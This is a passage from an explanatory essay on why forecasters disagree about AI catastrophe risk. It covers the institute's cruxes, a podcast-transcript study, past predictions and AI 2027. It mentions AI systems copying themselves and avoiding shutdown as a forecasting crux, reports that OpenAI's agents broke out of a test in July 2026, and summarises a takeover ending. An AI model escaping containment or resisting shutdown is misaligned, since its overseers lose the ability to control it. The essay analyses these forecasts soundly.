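Even this small change owed little to persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

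The two groups stayed deadlocked despite understanding each other's case. The typical doubter spent 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the typical concerned participant, and the doubters had extra reading and question sessions with specialists. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its opponents used.

### How much the best cruxes explained

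Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and chose a few dozen to forecast, nearly all of them due by 2030. The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, but that alone wouldn't settle the question, which covers all three abilities.

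Their example is a doubter called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, both aliases. The table gives their estimates of an existential catastrophe.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. Their views will move closer only if evaluators find nothing alarming, and then almost all of the change will be in Yael's view.

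Blake thought there was a 15 per cent chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22 per cent, which makes the expected gap about a point smaller than it is now. But Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today is already the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If we use Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points.

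The 5 per cent therefore doesn't show that facts hardly matter to these people. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. No single question is likely to move such a person far, although a surprising answer could.

Another crux, much closer to an intelligence explosion, was whether by 2030 an AI system would, without being asked, write and deploy software that was better than itself at writing AI software. Pascal, from the concerned group, gave this a 75 per cent chance, and a doubter called Ash gave it 10 per cent. Yet settling the question would have done little to change either one's view of the danger. If an AI system did this, Pascal's estimate of a catastrophe would rise only from 9 to 10 per cent, and Ash's from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

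The groups also disagreed about how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070, a pace at which it would double in about five years. The median estimate was 43 per cent in the concerned group and 2 per cent among the doubters, and the highest estimate from a doubter was below the lowest from the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

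### How fast the world can change

The two groups made surprisingly similar long-run forecasts about AI. Both saw about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The doubters saw a 30 per cent chance that AI will lead to a terrible outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance.

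Much of the disagreement about catastrophe was about takeoff. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the doubters' was 2450. The doubters thought that the last few per cent of tasks might take very long to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people would be slow to adopt what laboratories produced. Several concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that superintelligence would soon follow.

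The two groups' dates reflected different ideas of what is normal. The doubters tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which was bad for many less intelligent animals. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the doubters thought it extraordinary that AI should wipe out humanity, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humanity should survive alongside something much cleverer than itself.

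A participant called Teshi noticed that both groups multiplied probabilities, as Nielsen did. The doubters listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If a list has ten items, each with an even chance, the first method gives extinction a probability of about one in a thousand, and the second gives survival that same probability. The arithmetic is the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from which outcome each group thought needed explaining.

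The groups also trusted different people. One question was whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine doubters who answered it said the answer wouldn't affect their view at all. The doubters would have learned most from seeing other superforecasters become worried. That is reasonable for people who think the other side reasons badly, but it means one group may treat a piece of news as evidence while the other dismisses it.

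It is hard to tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with more moderate views may change their minds more easily. The participants' answers about hypothetical events were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group expected to become much more worried if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After an hour's thought, the typical member said the incidents would leave them less worried than before.

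### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same puzzle by analysing what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, had said about AI since 2018, rather than by bringing people together. Their paper, *Why They Disagree*, was first released in December 2025. In the September 2026 version, three AI models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

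Pairing every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
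| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers therefore disagreed mainly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about what would be good or bad. In one pair, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable. One of their root disagreements was over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depended on it. Much of the disagreement in the collaboration also depended on how fast AI would improve.

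Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a transcript could hide a moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models fill in missing premises, and the method does seem able to detect differences in values, which made up about a third of the disagreements over AI companions. But the added premises are guesses, and a model may well assign two guests the same ordinary view that human extinction is bad. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is better evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately than that they sorted disagreements correctly.

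The choice of podcast probably matters more. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the tension between researchers who work on bias and other present harms and those who work on uncontrollable AI. They think the two groups disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but also differ in their values, since the first gives priority to disadvantaged people today and the second to the greatest number of people, including future generations. A podcast about science and technology may have few guests from the first group.

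The collaboration produced probabilities, and participants could question one another and say what would change their minds, but there were only 22 of them. The podcast study covers hundreds of conversations with people who didn't know anyone would analyse them this way. However, when a guest says only that superintelligence is "far off", researchers can't go back and ask for a probability.

Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The collaboration does fit that conclusion, because some doubters said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high, which suggests that they cared about catastrophe as much as their opponents did. But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't sort the disagreements into moral and factual ones, and they left open how much social incentives and personality contributed. A person's sense that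 the world changes slowly would appear in a transcript as a forecast. The podcast study can therefore show that guests disagree about forecasts, but not why one guest finds a forecast of slow change natural and another finds it naive.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts.

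The most striking forecasting error was in mathematics. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This supports the people who expected more from AI, but less strongly than it seems to, because the AI questions were few and closely related. A forecaster who underestimated the general pace of progress in 2022 would have got nearly all of them wrong, so these errors count as roughly one large mistake. The experts did better, but they too had thought these outcomes unlikely.

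The institute also found no clear relation between how accurate forecasters were on the short-term questions it could score and how high they put the risk of extinction. If either the alarmed or the calm forecasters had been consistently more accurate, outsiders would have had a good reason to trust that group a little more about 2100.

In the spring of 2026, according to the institute's update on AI timelines, the median expert on its standing panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition was demanding: AI had to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Superforecasters no longer gave the later date, but the 2022 forecasts came from different people answering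 a different question.

One of the panel's earlier questions asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, so anyone who expected AI to stall could not answer accurately. Based on recent test results, the institute thinks the median expert is still underestimating progress.

### Dates that came and went

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked further back in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them more than half a century old. Forecasters most often expected it 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to excite people, but the forecaster has probably moved on to something else by the time the prediction fails.

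Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Many people have cited this as proof that experts know nothing about the subject. Katja Grace later found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predicted dates doesn't depend on that comparison. But the collection includes only predictions that somebody thought worth publishing, and a researcher who expected AI to take two hundred years had little reason to publish that.

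Among the proponents, Vernor Vinge made the best-known prediction that is still open. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and a little over four years remain until the end of 2030. Ray Kurzweil has stood by his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity for about two decades. In 1999 most people in the field thought 2029 was absurdly early, but it no longer looks that way. His record on other technology is weaker. He scored his predictions about 2009 at 86 per cent, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong scored them much lower and judged more than half of his predictions about 2019 plainly wrong.

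Other proponents' forecasts were much too early. I. J. Good's dates had passed by 2000. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away and would educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, guessed that AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

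Sceptics have their own list of embarrassments, usually involving things that AI would never do, or not for a very long time:

- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later.
- In January 2022 LeCun said on Fridman's podcast that even a vastly larger language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.
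- In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get top marks on most of his university exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later, and Caplan conceded.

Anyone can make either side look foolish by choosing examples from these lists, and nobody has collected a fair sample of what both sides said. Proponents have mostly been wrong about when AI would match people's general intelligence, while sceptics mostly underestimated how soon it would gain particular skills, and some wrongly thought those skills would require general intelligence.

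Neither list provides much evidence about the explosion itself. Minsky's machine, if he predicted it, was supposed to educate itself after reaching the human level, but it never reached that level. Neither did Good's or Yudkowsky's. Because their forecasts failed at this first step, the later step, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, has never been tested.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a story about a fictional company, with dates that readers can check. In the story, AI becomes better at programming than the best humans in March 2027. The company then uses it to speed up research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. In one ending AI kills everybody, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control. Not all of the writers thought 2027 was the most reasonable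 central guess, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* described a world full of chatbots before most people had heard of them. The essay is famous partly because its predictions turned out well, and plenty of forgotten essays from that year presumably got theirs wrong, but its predictions were specific enough that they could have failed badly.

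Critics of *AI 2027* focused on the model behind the first date. It extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In one important version, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, regardless of what AI can do at the start.

Under these assumptions, an AI system that can now do 15-minute tasks would take about 37 months to manage a task that takes a person ten years. A system sixty times less capable, limited to 15-second tasks, would take about 41 months. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, the weaker system would be more than two years behind instead of four months. The assumption of shrinking doubling times therefore largely determines the forecast, and the critics argued that past data gave little support for that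 particular curve. The team corrected parts of the model and later replaced it. There can be good reasons to expect shrinking doubling times, including the feedback loop in the story, but a model that assumes them isn't separate evidence that the loop will be strong.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They found that what they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. Simply slowing the story's timeline to that pace would put the superhuman programmer in about March 2028 and superintelligence in about May 2029.

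People who grade their own forecasts may grade generously, although 65 per cent isn't a flattering mark. The bigger limitation is that the forecasts for 2025 were the easy ones. They mainly describe better AI assistants and larger data centres, which someone who thinks r is one half could have predicted just as well. That person's forecasts would start to differ from Kokotajlo's in the chapters on 2027.

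### Why benchmark results are indirect evidence

Most of the evidence in these arguments about who was right comes from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters like them because they produce a clear number on a known date. But a result can only be evidence for one side over the other if the two sides expected different results.

Suppose a proponent gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would pass some test by 2026, and a sceptic gave 60 per cent. If AI passes, someone who had found them equally credible should now favour the proponent, but only by 60 to 40. If both had said 90 per cent, a pass would give no reason to favour either. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on the shorter-range questions, despite their large disagreement about extinction. In the collaboration, the typical pair expected to disagree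 slightly more once they knew whether AI could solve new mathematical problems.

The tests also leave out most of what an intelligence explosion would require. Test designers choose problems with answers they can check, whereas a researcher has to decide which problem is worth months of work and may not learn for a long time whether the choice was good. Developers can train their systems on similar problems, so scores may rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Developers can also raise scores by buying more computers. Passing every test wouldn't show that r is above 1.

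Some results do count against the sceptics, though. LeCun based his prediction about the table on the claim that text alone doesn't contain enough information about the physical world, and the chatbots' success is evidence against that claim. Someone who is repeatedly wrong about what AI can't do should become less confident that obstacles stand between today's systems and automated research.

Questions about how fast AI is improving would be more useful than questions about what it can do. One of the collaboration's cruxes was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month before 2030. Both groups thought this could hardly happen unless AI was improving itself, and even the concerned group gave it only a 16.5 per cent chance. The collaboration did not list the less dramatic question of whether each doubling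 of efficiency would still come sooner than the last at a laboratory that had stopped adding computers.
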